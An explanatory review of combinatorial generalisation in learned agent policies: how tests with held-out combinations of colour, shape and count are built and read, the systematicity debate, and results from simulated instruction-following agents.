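# Combinatorial generalisation as a test of learned policies: familiar colours, shapes and counts in new combinations

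## What combinatorial generalisation is and what it asks of a learner

Combinatorial generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar properties correctly. For example, someone who has handled blue plates but only red cups can still fetch a blue cup when asked. In machine learning, this ability matters for policies. A policy is the learned rule an agent, such as a robot arm or a character in a simulated room, uses to choose actions based on what it observes and any instructions it receives. Training covers some combinations of colour, shape, number and place, but the policy will eventually encounter others in use.

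Combinatorial generalisation matters because there are far more combinations of properties than individual values. Ten properties with four values each have forty values in total but 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A training set can easily contain all forty values, but it is unlikely to contain all the combinations. A policy that can handle only combinations it has seen in training will therefore keep encountering cases it cannot handle.

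Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) point out in *Relational Structural Causal Models* that the field has no agreed definition of combinatorial generalisation. Some researchers treat "compositional generalisation" as a synonym, while others use it more broadly to include the chaining of skills or subtasks.

### One game, 64 combinations

In a simple example game, an agent stands in a room with several groups of objects. It receives an instruction, such as "collect the three red cubes", and earns a reward if it picks up the matching group. The groups that do not match are called distractors. The objects come in four colours (red, blue, green, yellow) and four shapes (cube, ball, cone, ring), and each group has one to four members. Colour, shape and count are attributes, meaning properties that can vary separately, and red is a value of the attribute colour. A combination consists of one value for each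 attribute, so the game has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations.

Suppose the designer of the game makes three red cubes a held-out combination, one that never appears in training. The agent still collects three blue cubes, one red cube, three red cones and so on, so it meets three, red and cube many times, but never all at once. If it collects three red cubes correctly at the test, zero-shot (without any further training on the test cases), it has generalised combinatorially, at least in this one cell of the grid. A request for five red cubes or three purple ones would test extrapolation instead, since training contained no fives and no purple.

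In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the formal description of such a set-up usually starts with the Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the chance of each next state from the present state and the action taken, and a reward. It describes a single environment, and generalisation needs a collection of them. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the contextual Markov decision process, which adds a context, similar to a level number or a list of settings. The context is drawn at random at the start of an episode and stays the same until the end. It may affect where things start, what the agent observes, how the world responds and what earns a reward, but not which actions are available.

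In the collecting game the context holds the named combination together with the layout of the room. The instruction reveals the part about the target, as it must, since otherwise no single policy could earn the reward in every episode. A generalisation problem is then a choice of two sets of contexts, one for training and one for testing, and the aim is a high average reward on the test set. Many papers also report the generalisation gap:

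gap = average reward on training contexts − average reward on test contexts

An agent that acts at random does equally badly on the training and test sets, so its gap is zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend the gap only as a supplement to the test score.

### Inside, between and beyond the values in training

The distance between a test context and the training contexts matters a great deal. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated world that has two adjustable numbers, friction and gravity strength. In each training episode, one of these stays at 1 while the other takes any value between 0.5 and 1. On a chart with one number along each axis, the training episodes form two adjoining edges of a square.

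A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 1 lies on one of those edges, and the survey calls this interpolation. With friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5, both values appeared in training, but never together. The survey calls this combinatorial interpolation, and the test with three red cubes in the collecting game is of the same kind. Friction 0.2 with gravity 0.5 is extrapolation, and so is friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5.

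The survey also describes combinatorial interpolation as the region inside the convex hull of the training set, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around it. This doesn't quite fit the example, because the convex hull of two adjoining edges of a square is a triangle, and the point (0.5, 0.5) lies outside it. The plainer description, values that occurred separately in training but never together, does fit. It also suits attributes like colour, which have no natural order and so no "between".

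Whether an attribute has an order affects how hard the test should be. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered attribute to be easiest, followed by new combinations of unordered values, then values beyond the range of an ordered attribute (five cubes after training on one to four), and finally wholly new values of an unordered attribute, such as purple. They do not expect standard reinforcement learning to extrapolate without prior knowledge or adaptation during the test. Results in individual experiments can differ from this ranking. The test also gets harder as more attributes are recombined at once.

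In the friction and gravity example, the two numbers never move away from 1 together during training, so the policy gets no evidence that they can vary independently. If training had covered a broad band of joint values, the corner at (0.5, 0.5) would still have been new, but the training data would have included the two effects together. Training can therefore cover every individual value and still provide very little evidence about how the values combine.

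### New features or new objects

Suppose a learner trains on one red cube and on three blue cubes, and is then tested on three red cubes. The test recombines familiar features, but changing the count also changes how many objects the room contains. Ejaz and Bareinboim distinguish these two kinds of change. In feature-combination generalisation, the objects and their relations stay the same and only their features are recombined, as when a learner trains on blue circles and red squares and is then tested on blue squares. In object-combination generalisation, the set of objects itself changes, often along with its size, as when a learner goes from a stack of two blocks to a stack of three.

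Generalising to new counts also differs mathematically from recombining colours and shapes. A function of one object's colour and shape always takes two inputs. A function of everything in the room must accept any number of objects and should return the same answer whatever their order. Averaging or summing over objects builds both properties into a network, which otherwise has to learn them. An agent could therefore recombine colours and shapes faultlessly in rooms with two objects but fail in rooms with three.

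The objects in a scene can also change while their number stays the same. In *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2022), each scene contains a fixed number of objects drawn from a library. A library of four cars, with two in each scene, gives six possible scenes, and a learner that has seen every car in some of them should handle the pairs it hasn't seen. Zhao and colleagues count only this as compositional generalisation. A car from outside the library is a different problem, as purple is in the collecting game.

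### A table and a rule that fit the same data

It is easier to see why a policy that has mastered its training might fail on three red cubes if we treat the policy as having only one job, which is to turn the three words of the instruction into a description of the group to collect. There are 64 possible instructions and 64 possible descriptions.

A learner could follow the instructions using a table with 64 entries, one for each instruction, filled in separately. It could also use a rule with 12 parts, each linking one word to its meaning: four for colours, four for shapes and four for counts. The rule looks up the part for each word in an instruction and combines the results.

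If training covers 48 of the combinations and leaves out 16, with each of the twelve values still occurring somewhere, both solutions can reach a perfect score on the 48. The rule also gets the other 16 right, because the 48 combinations have already fixed all twelve of its parts. The table has 16 blank entries that training does not constrain. Each could hold any of 64 descriptions, so there are 64¹⁶ ways to fill them in, or about 8 × 10²⁸, and only one is correct. Only a test on the omitted combinations can distinguish the table from the rule, because both can score perfectly in training and in fresh rooms with the same 48 instructions.

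A learner might generalise only partly, treating each combination of colour and shape as a single unit and count as a separate one, which takes 16 + 4 = 20 parts. It would collect three red cubes correctly if it had seen red cubes in other numbers, so an experimenter who held out only three red cubes would overestimate how well it generalises. The learner would fail if the experimenter held out red cubes in every number, even though the colour and the shape were both familiar.

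The same argument applies to a neural network, although it is not literally a table or a rule of twelve parts. Both kinds of solution fit the training data, so which one the network learns must depend on the architecture, the training procedure or the richness of what it observes during training. The rule is also not guaranteed to hold for new combinations. A designer could make every group of three red cubes explode on contact without changing any of the 48 training combinations. Kirk and colleagues argue more generally that improving generalisation without further assumptions is an underspecified goal, and that what helps in some settings could harm in others.

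For changes in the set of objects, Ejaz and Bareinboim prove a theorem to the same effect. They illustrate it with a model of traffic in which a car brakes if any signal that controls it shows "walk" to pedestrians or if any pedestrian in its path is crossing, except that the outcome is randomly reversed one time in five. A rival model replaces "any signal" with "an odd number of signals". If no car is controlled by more than one signal, the two models make identical predictions, so data from such scenes cannot distinguish them. But when a car is controlled by two signals, both showing "walk", and nobody is crossing, the chance of braking is 0.8 under the original model and 0.2 under the rival. The theorem states that such a rival always exists, whatever the true model and whichever scenes the learner has observed.

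Ejaz and Bareinboim show two ways to handle an unseen combination, by making an assumption or by adding training data. If the modeller assumes that only whether any signal is present matters, data from one-signal scenes are enough to settle the two-signal case. Without that assumption, their neural models failed on the two-signal car after training on a one-signal scene, but recovered once the training data included a second scene. Where the data don't settle a case, the modeller has to rely on an assumption, which may be wrong.

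### Separating, binding and steering

The rule of twelve parts was easy to apply because its inputs were neat words and its outputs were neat descriptions. A policy that works from camera images starts with pixels, and has to do three things before it can use anything like this rule.

The policy must separate the attributes, so that it responds to red in the same way for cubes and balls. If most red groups in training were cubes and most blue groups were balls, the policy may learn to treat sharp corners as part of what "red" means, with little loss in its training score. When asked for three red balls, it may then head for three green cubes because they have sharp corners. It has seen red in training but has not learned to respond to red separately from shape.

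The learner also needs binding, which means keeping track of which values belong to the same object. A policy could separate colour from shape perfectly but store only a list of the colours and shapes in the room. It would then store the same list (red, blue, cube, ball) for a room with red cubes and blue balls as for a room with red balls and blue cubes. From that list, it cannot determine whether the room contains any red cubes, let alone where they are, and better colour vision would not help. Actions need binding as well. Zhao and colleagues study models that predict what an action will do and keep each object in a separate slot. Because the objects in an image have no fixed order, the model has to work out which slot an action applies to. They prove that, in their setting, a model that does this correctly can generalise perfectly to new combinations of known objects.

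Finally, each attribute must affect the correct part of the action. In the library of four cars, the cars face north, south, east and west, and the commands (forward, backward, left, right) are relative to the car. "Right" therefore sends a north-facing car east and a south-facing car west. A learner that associates "right" with east may correctly recognise the south-facing car and assign the command to it, but still predict the wrong move. The learner has to use the car's orientation to predict the move, and if the cars also had colours, it should ignore them.

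Words can fail to generalise in the same way. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, taught a simulated agent to find named objects and, for six of them, also to find something that was *not* the named object. When they tested "not" with other objects, the agent went, more often than chance, to the object it should have avoided. They suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a list of the other objects paired with "not" in training, and so had not learned "not" as an operation it could apply to any object.

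All of these failures look the same from outside, because in each one the agent goes to the wrong place. They need different remedies, but the success rate on held-out combinations alone is not enough to tell which failure occurred.

### The dispute over systematicity

Researchers have long argued about whether ordinary neural networks can do any of this reliably, and the argument began with human thought. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. They started from a property they called systematicity, meaning that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) restates this as the claim that there are no "punctate" minds, meaning minds that can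 understand the thought that Ann introduced Bill to Claire but not the thought that Bill introduced Claire to Ann.

A symbolic system, which computes by rearranging symbols according to rules, explains this with almost no extra assumptions. It represents the thought as I(a, b, c), where I is the relation of introducing and a, b and c stand for Ann, Bill and Claire. A system that can build this expression has the relation and the terms as separate pieces, so by default it can also build I(b, c, a). A neural network may instead represent the whole thought as a pattern of activity with no separate pieces for Ann, Bill, Claire and the introducing. In that case, understanding one sentence does not guarantee that the network understands the other.

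The complaint is about explanation, and does not predict that networks will fail tests. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could manage with a list of the four, which is probably the most efficient way to store so small a language, but the list doesn't explain why every speaker has all four sentences and never just three. By the same reasoning, an agent using a table with all 64 entries correctly filled in would play the collecting game flawlessly, but the table would not explain that success. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) describes Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand as one about mental representations, which must be systematic for inferences to be systematic. They accepted that a network might implement a symbol system, as *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) recounts, but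 held that the symbols would then provide the explanation and that the network would be a matter for neurology.

Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, did agree that it takes ingenuity to get systematicity out of a network. He proposed combining a vector for each role (the one who introduces, say) with a vector for whoever fills it, which comes close to building constituent structure into the network. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa instead challenged the symbolic side. As *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports his argument, a Turing machine whose symbols are John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears need not produce "Mary loves John" just because it produces "John loves Mary". If so, systematicity needs explaining in symbolic systems as well. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that one can contrive a symbolic system with gaps, but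 reply that the gaps require extra clauses in its rules, so anyone who proposes them has to justify them. That seems a fair reply if simplicity counts as an explanation, which is roughly what Aizawa's side would dispute.

Later advocates of built-in structure have given networks explicit graphs of objects and relations, arranged modules according to the grammar of the instruction, or coupled the network to a symbolic program. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni instead used a standard network, and claimed in 2023 to have met the challenge by training it on many miniature languages in which nonsense words stand for coloured discs or for operations on them, such as "repeat three times". In the test, the network had to combine the operations with a word it had seen only on its own. Goodale and Mascarenhas re-examined the model and report that it did poorly on operations even slightly outside the range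 of its training and behaved unsystematically on many problems within that range. They add that success would not have settled the matter, because Lake and Baroni do not explain why their training should guarantee it.

Other researchers doubt that the designer has to supply the structure. Hill and colleagues suggest that systematic generalisation may be an "emergent property" of an agent acting in a rich environment. Their agent is a fairly generic network with no symbolic machinery. They attribute its successes to the number of words and objects it encounters, a limited point of view that moves with it, and the variety of what it observes as it moves. They also point out that human reasoning is often not perfectly systematic, which makes all-or-nothing systematicity an odd standard for a network.

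Both camps can find support in the same result. Hill and colleagues found that their agent's trouble with "not" shrank as it practised the word on more objects. To them, this is systematicity emerging from experience. A follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn will answer that a symbolic system would not have needed to practise object by object, and that a high score on held-out objects does not guarantee success on the next one. Experiments on policies measure behaviour, so they give direct evidence of how far and how often networks recombine what they have learned, but only indirect evidence of whether anything about a network explains it. Hill and colleagues accept this limit. They observe that networks generalise well in some cases and badly in others, and they want to find out which conditions lead to each.

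## How a recombination test is built and read

To find out when a policy can recombine what it knows, an experimenter has to control which combinations appear in training. The basic tool is independent randomisation, drawing each attribute separately so that no attribute's value predicts another's. In the collecting game, a program would pick a group's colour, shape and count separately, each at random from four equally likely values.

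Suppose the designer skips this step, and every red group in training consists of cubes and every blue group of balls. A policy that responds only to colour and one that responds only to shape will then act identically in every training episode. An episode with a red ball could distinguish them, but more episodes of red cubes and blue balls would not.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) prove the equivalent result for image classifiers in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. Any network that correctly classifies every image by colour fits the correlated training data perfectly, as does any network that correctly classifies every image by shape. No network can do both, because the two rules give different answers for a red ball.

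In practice, networks rely on some cues much more than others. Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network on simple drawn figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label equally well, and repeated the training from ten random starting points. When they tested the networks on every combination of these features, all three kinds relied mainly on colour. Their explanation is that colour is a simpler cue to describe, and that far more settings of a network's weights implement simple cues than complicated ones.

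On photographs of faces, neither age, gender nor ethnicity fully accounted for the networks' perfect training scores, which suggests that the networks also used some cue nobody had labelled. Independent randomisation can miss such cues too, because designers can only randomise attributes they have thought of. If red groups always happen to stand near the door, a policy may learn to use the door as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but not after recombination.

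The designer also needs to know what each episode contained. Kirk and colleagues point out that many game environments build each level from a random seed, with no separate controls for colour or count, which makes it hard to verify that a test combination is new. They recommend environments that generate some details at random but let the experimenter control the attributes under study.

### Three training sets for one game

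The collecting game has 64 combinations, and its designer could train on very different selections of them. We can number each attribute's values from 0 to 3 in this order: red, blue, green, yellow for colour; cube, ball, cone, ring for shape; and one, two, three, four for count.

A diagonal training set shows each colour, shape and count in only one combination. Here it consists of one red cube, two blue balls, three green cones and four yellow rings. Picking out one of four equally likely shapes takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, or two yes-or-no questions. In the diagonal set, the colour alone supplies both bits, and it also determines the count.

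An orthogonal training set is a small set in which every pair of values from different attributes appears equally often. One way to build it is to let every colour meet every shape and set the count by the rule

count = (colour + shape) mod 4

where "mod 4" means the remainder after dividing by 4. Yellow cones get (3 + 2) mod 4 = 1, which stands for two objects. This gives 16 combinations. Knowing that a group is red now reveals nothing about its shape or its count, but knowing that it is red and made of cones reveals that there are three. Three red cubes are absent from the set, although each pair of their values occurs in it, in three red cones, three green cubes and one red cube.

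The full set contains all 64 combinations, so it leaves nothing to hold out and serves as a reference.

| | Diagonal | Orthogonal | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations in training | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Combinations left for testing | 60 | 48 | 0 |
| Pairs of values covered, out of 48 | 12 | 48 | 48 |
| What colour reveals about shape | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| What colour and shape together reveal about count | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
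| Words needed to find the target in training | 1 | 2 | up to 3 |

The last row assumes that the room holds only groups from the training set. Two groups from the diagonal set never share a value, so any one word of the instruction identifies the target. Two groups from the orthogonal set share at most one value, so any two words are enough. Three red cubes can appear beside two red cubes only with the full set, and the policy then has to use the count. An orthogonal set therefore rules out shortcuts based on one attribute, but not those based on two. A policy that ignored the count word could score perfectly in training and then have no basis for choosing between three red cubes and two red cubes in the test.

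In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on sets with this structure. The arm had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons.

Holding out any combination makes the attributes dependent in the training data, so a policy that never meets red cubes could learn that red things are not cubes. The dependence is small if the designer removes only one cell. In a grid of four colours and four shapes, with red cubes missing and the other cells equally common, colour carries about 0.07 bits of information about shape, compared with 2 bits in the diagonal set.

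### Which cells settle the rest

How many combinations does a learner need in principle? That depends on the rule it is trying to learn, and the easiest rule to analyse is a sum. Suppose each object in the game is worth some number of points, made up of a part for its colour and a part for its shape:

points(colour, shape) = a(colour) + b(shape)

Suppose also that a red cube is worth 5 points, a red ball 7 and a blue cube 6. Going from cube to ball adds 2 points whatever the colour, so a blue ball must be worth 8. The learner can calculate this as 6 + 7 − 5, without knowing how the red cube's 5 points divide between "red" and "cube".

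A graph shows when this works in general. It has a dot for every colour and every shape, and a line joins a colour to a shape if training contains that pair. The training data determine the value of a held-out pair exactly when a chain of lines connects its colour to its shape. For the blue ball, the chain runs from blue to cube to red to ball. Alternately adding and subtracting the observed values along this chain leaves only a(blue) + b(ball).

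Without a chain, a held-out pair's value could be anything. The learner could add 10 to every colour part in one connected group of dots and subtract 10 from every shape part in that group. All the observed sums would stay the same, but a held-out pair with only its colour in the group would gain 10 points.

According to *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024), Dong and Ma (2022) studied this linking condition. The 2024 paper gives an exact version for any number of attributes. It represents each combination as a row of zeros and ones, with a one for each attribute value present. The data determine a held-out combination if its row is a weighted sum of observed rows whose weights add up to 1. For the blue ball, the weights are 1, 1 and −1.

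A 4 × 4 grid of colours and shapes can be drawn as eight dots, one for each colour and each shape, with a line for each pair seen in training. Training only on the diagonal gives four separate lines and leaves the other 12 cells undetermined, however many times the learner sees each pair. Connecting all eight dots takes at least seven lines, for example those from one full row and one full column (4 + 4 − 1 = 7).

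Which combinations are in the training set matters more than how many there are. Suppose a designer trains a policy on every pairing of red, blue and green with cubes, balls and cones, plus yellow rings. These ten combinations include every colour and shape, but yellow appears only on rings, and rings appear only in yellow, so the training data leave the other six combinations undetermined.

The fraction of combinations needed shrinks quickly as the number of attributes grows. With ten attributes of four values each, a sum has only 1 + 10 × 3 = 31 quantities to determine, so 31 well-chosen combinations could be enough to predict all 1,048,576. A random sample can also be enough. According to *Compositional Risk Minimization*, for m attributes with d values each, the sample size can grow in proportion to md + d log d, while the full grid has dᵐ cells.

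Real policies and their tasks need not be additive. The cars in the previous section, for example, turn left or right relative to the way they face. If a step east counts as +1 and a step west as −1, a north-facing car told to go right moves +1, a south-facing car told to go right moves −1, and a north-facing car told to go left moves −1. An additive policy that fits these three cases would move a south-facing car told to go left by −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, or three steps west, but the correct move is one step east.

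In compass bearings, however, the same task is a sum. The car's direction of travel is its heading plus or minus 90 degrees, so a heading of 180 degrees minus 90 gives 90, which is east. Whether the observed cells determine the others can therefore depend on how a network represents the answer, which the designer of the training set doesn't usually control.

Some designers build an additive structure into the network. The image generator in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) could draw two balls in the upper half of a picture although no training image had shown both there, while a generator without the additive structure could not. The paper's theory requires the training examples to form one connected region, and the model recovered the balls' positions less well when the examples did not form one.

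A looser kind of sum allows each part to depend on a pair of inputs. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) considers a learner that sees a cue telling it which of two features to respond to. Such a sum can handle a new pairing of the features if each has already appeared with that cue. But if two cues both mean "respond to colour" and some colours have appeared with only one of them, the learner would have to recognise that the cues mean the same thing, which a sum over familiar pairs cannot do.

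*Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared robot policies trained on data with different patterns of coverage, meaning different combinations and pairs of values. The "L" pattern covers one row and one column, while the "stair" pattern changes one attribute at a time in turn. On a 4 × 4 grid, both use seven cells and link every value, so they would be equally informative if policies were exactly additive. Gao and colleagues expected the stair to work better because its combinations are more varied, which makes sense only if policies are not exactly additive.

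### Ways to hold combinations out

The mildest test removes one combination from the training data. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group picked orange ducks at random as the combination to remove. They cut every episode that contained one, about 23,000, but kept other orange objects and ducks of other colours. They cut episodes even if nobody mentioned the duck, which matters because an agent can learn what an orange duck looks like from seeing one in the background. But the agent still trains on many similar combinations, so success is weak evidence that it would cope with fewer. The result may also depend on which combination the experimenter picks.

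A stricter test holds out a whole block of combinations. Hill and colleagues divided the colours into two sets and the shapes into two sets, trained on three of the four resulting blocks and tested on the fourth. With four colours and four shapes, each split in half, the policy trains on 12 combinations and is tested on four. If yellow rings are in the test block, the policy has seen yellow on only two shapes and rings in only two colours. The training combinations still link all the colours and shapes, so adding a colour effect to a shape effect could fill in the missing block.

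Training only on the diagonal is an even harsher test. The training data do not determine the correct outputs for the other cells, even when each output is a sum of separate contributions from each attribute. A low score therefore does not show that the policy cannot recombine attributes, and a high score must be partly due to the policy's architecture, its training procedure or earlier training on other data.

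The diagonal is more useful for finding which attribute a policy relies on. In a cue-conflict test, two attributes that identified the same object in training belong to different objects. An agent in a maze might have to choose between an object with the right colour and one with the right shape. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained robot policies further training in which, for instance, each colour always went with one type of object. They then placed a blue star and a red cup on the table and told the robot to grasp the blue cup. A policy that reached for the star was following colour, and one that reached for the cup was following object type.

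Qi and colleagues turn these choices into a "factor dominance rate". If N₁ is the number of trials in which the policy followed one attribute and N₂ the number in which it followed the other, then

rate = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

apart from a tiny term that prevents division by zero. The rate runs from −1 to 1, and zero means neither attribute dominates. For colour against type of object, the rate was positive for all six policies, from 0.175 to 0.573. In other words, colour won between 59% and 79% of the trials in which the policy followed one or the other.

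This rate measures a preference and leaves out correct trials. Qi and colleagues also set verbs against objects in instructions the robot *could* carry out. A policy that succeeded in 380 of 400 such trials and followed the verb in its 20 errors would have a dominance rate of 1, the same as a policy that followed the verb every time. The dominance rate should therefore be reported with a success rate.

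For classifiers, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a related method of labelling the test images once by each cue and checking which set of labels the model matches. It suggests using off-diagonal combinations and predicts accuracy near chance on the cues the model ignores. The expected accuracy depends on which cells the test includes. On the whole 4 × 4 grid, a model that uses only colour matches the shape labels in the four diagonal cells out of 16, or 25% of the time, which is chance. If the test leaves out the diagonal, the same model matches the shape labels 0% of the time. A shape score of zero would then be a sign that the model relies entirely on colour, not that it has particular difficulty with shapes.

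Tests can also change the number of objects, either within the range seen in training or beyond it. Kirk and colleagues expect policies to cope better with new numbers of objects if training included several different numbers. Adding objects also makes the room more crowded and, if the objects are possible targets, creates more ways to choose wrongly. A fair test has to separate these side effects from the effect of the new number itself.

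### What a success rate can hide

Suppose a policy has to fetch a named object from a room with two objects in it. The distractor shares the target's colour half the time and its shape the other half. A policy that reads only the colour word always succeeds if the colours differ. If the colours match, it has to pick at random and succeeds half the time. Its overall score is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%

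The policy has learned nothing about shape, but its score of 75% could be mistaken for reasonably good generalisation. A policy that understood both words but fumbled a quarter of its attempts would also score 75%. Splitting the score by type of distractor distinguishes the two, because the policy that uses only colour gets 100% and 50%, while the clumsy one gets 75% on both.

If the distractor never shared the target's colour, the colour reader would score 100%. The choice of distractors therefore determines which words a test examines. The DeepMind group asked the agent to lift an orange duck in rooms that also contained ducks of other colours. Those ducks test whether the agent uses the word "orange", but testing whether it uses "duck" requires other orange objects in the room.

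The generalisation gap, the training score minus the test score, can be just as misleading. If the colour reader scores 75% in both training and test, its gap is zero, and so is the gap of a policy that acts at random. A policy that falls from 98% in training to 90% in test has a gap of eight points but is still the best of the three.

Kirk and colleagues see some use for the gap between training and test performance. Someone planning to use a method in a new setting might prefer a slightly weaker one whose performance changes little between the two. But the comparison only makes sense if the training and test sets are equally hard. If the test rooms happen to contain easier distractors, the gap can shrink to zero even though the policy handles new combinations badly.

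### Controls

The most direct comparison is with a second policy trained on the same amount of data without the exclusion. If both policies fail on three red cubes, the missing combination probably did not cause the failure. The DeepMind group made a similar comparison with an agent trained on all the data, but that agent also had more episodes.

A designer comparing training sets that cover different numbers of combinations can equalise either the total number of demonstrations or the number per combination, but not both. With a total of 960, each combination gets 240 demonstrations in the diagonal set, 60 in the orthogonal set and 15 in the full set. Wang and colleagues fix the total, which suits their question about how best to use a limited number of demonstrations.

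A score should also be reported with its chance level. Random choice succeeds 50% of the time with two objects and 20% with five, so a fall from 90% with two objects to 80% with five represents little loss of skill. A score below chance can show that training steered an agent towards the wrong object. After practising "not" on six objects, Hill and colleagues' agent scored 40% on new ones, where guessing would have scored 50%.

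Repeated training runs matter because the same data can produce different policies from different random starting points. Hill and colleagues trained five agents per condition, and a difference of six percentage points between two of their environments was still compatible with chance. Each combination also needs enough test trials, though these cannot replace more training runs. With 30 trials and a true success rate of 75%, the measured rate will often be off by eight percentage points. This is a particular problem if the experimenter has held out only one combination.

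Experimenters should also score the choice of target separately from the execution of the movement. In an early experiment by the DeepMind group, the agent had to put a named object on a bed. The simplest version of the agent, trained only to copy human actions, learned to put objects on the bed but seemed to choose them at random. Its success rate alone would not have shown whether it was choosing objects at random or choosing correctly and then dropping them.

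Wang and colleagues separate the two problems differently. After training the policy on the diagonal set, they give it one demonstration of each combination. That is too little to teach the movements well from scratch, so a large improvement suggests that the policy already had the skills but was directing them wrongly. This method helps diagnose the failure, but it is not a zero-shot test because the policy has now seen every combination once.

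Pretraining is the hardest thing to control for. If a robot policy starts from a model trained on a huge collection of images, text or robot data, that collection may have included combinations missing from the experimenter's own data. Even Wang and colleagues, who train their policy's movements from scratch, use a pretrained image encoder. One check is to train the same policy without pretraining. When Gao and colleagues did this with a real robot, success in settings that tested new combinations fell from 59 out of 90 to 28 out of 90. The drop shows how much pretraining helped, but not whether the policy learned from it how to recombine or had simply seen similar scenes. To find out, an experimenter has to search the pretraining data for the held-out combinations, or use combinations so odd that they are unlikely to be there.

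## Simulated agents told to find a new colour and shape

An agent trained entirely in a simulator starts with random weights, so there is no pretraining to control for, and the experimenter can list every object and instruction it has encountered. The agents in this section are much smaller than current systems, and most are several years old, so their scores don't show what agents can do today. They are useful because researchers could change one feature of the training, retrain the agent and test whether it still followed instructions about new combinations.

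### Two objects the agent has never met

In an early test, Hermann, Hill and colleagues put an agent in a room with two objects and gave it an instruction such as "blue ladder" (*Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, 2017). The agent received a reward for picking the right object and a penalty for picking the wrong one. The world's 40 shapes and 13 colours made 520 pairs. The agent trained on about 90% of them and was tested on the rest.

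Both objects in each test room came from held-out pairs. If the distractor had been familiar, the agent could have found the target by picking the only object it had no name for.

One group of agents trained on single words ("red", "ladder") as well as pairs, and another trained on pairs alone. Both learned to follow new pairs, so an agent can work out what "red" means without ever being given the word on its own. The agents trained on pairs alone needed fewer episodes, and Hermann and colleagues suggest this is because a two-word instruction carries more information per episode.

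The size of the effect is hard to judge. The paper's learning curves average only the best five of 16 settings, which makes the results look better. It is also unclear how many pairs were left out of training. According to the text, training excluded every pair containing any of five shapes or four colours. Taken literally, that removes 205 of the 520 pairs, or 39%. But the agents trained on pairs alone would then never have heard "red", so they could not have learned it. If training excluded only the pairs that combine one of the five shapes with one of the four colours, just 20 pairs were missing, or 4%. Neither figure matches the 10% given with the results.

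The design also helped the agent in two ways. With reward alone, the agent failed to learn even single words after millions of episodes, so the researchers added other tasks, such as predicting the next image and predicting the words of the instruction from the current view. Practice at naming what it sees may push a network to separate colour from shape. Where word order didn't matter, the agent also represented an instruction as the sum of one vector per word, so "red ladder" was the vector for "red" plus the vector for "ladder", whether or not the agent had met the pair. This made new pairs easy to handle on the language side, though the agent still had to connect the sum to what it saw.

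### A plainer network

In Hill and colleagues' agent, a small network processes the image, and a recurrent network (one with a memory that it updates at each step) processes the instruction word by word instead of summing the words. A second recurrent network takes both results and chooses an action.

The colour and shape task uses ten colours and ten shapes, each split into groups of eight and two. The four pairs that combine the two smaller groups are held out for the test: red hats, green hats, red ice lollies and green ice lollies. Training covers the other 96 pairs, so before the test the agent has seen red on eight shapes and hats in eight colours.

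The distractor shares either its colour or its shape with the target, so an agent that used only one of the two words would score about 75%, as calculated earlier. The agents scored 97% in a 3D world and 91% in a flat grid world viewed from above, so they must have used both words on pairs they had never seen. The difference between the two worlds was not significant (p = 0.20).

This is good evidence of recombination, but the conditions were favourable because training covered 96% of the pairs. Hill and colleagues also trained agents on only half the pairs. A grid held four objects of one kind and four of another, and the agent had to collect all four of the correct kind. Some agents were told the name of the correct kind, and others had to find it by trial and error. Both groups did well above chance on the unseen half, which Hill and colleagues take as a sign that language may not be what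 makes agents systematic.

That experiment is weaker than it looks because the researchers, to compare the two groups fairly, counted only episodes in which the agent's first choice was right. After a correct first choice, the agent can succeed by collecting more objects that look the same, without separating colour from shape. The score therefore does not measure how often the name of a new pair led an agent to choose the right object first.

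### The orange duck

The DeepMind group that removed orange ducks from its training data tested a very different agent, which learned mainly by imitating recordings of people giving each other instructions in a simulated playroom. It therefore had to handle untidy human language and many kinds of task. After training, the group asked it to lift an orange duck or to answer the question, "What colour is the duck?"

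The agent trained without orange ducks did almost as well as a control agent trained with them. According to the main text, the control trained on all the data, but according to an appendix, it trained on the same number of episodes as the restricted agent. The discrepancy hardly matters, because episodes with orange ducks made up only about 4% of the full set of 548,000, too few for a shortage of data to explain much of the difference in performance.

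The question about colour adds usefully to the lifting test because the agent had seen many ducks but no orange ones, so guessing from the usual colours of ducks would always be wrong. To answer correctly, the agent had to judge the colour separately from the object. This shows that recombination can also emerge in an agent that learns by imitation from ordinary speech. The group expected similar results for other combinations but tested only this one.

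### Does a richer world help?

Hill and colleagues compared agents in several conditions to test their idea that systematic generalisation emerges from acting in a rich environment. Some of these comparisons isolate a cause much better than others.

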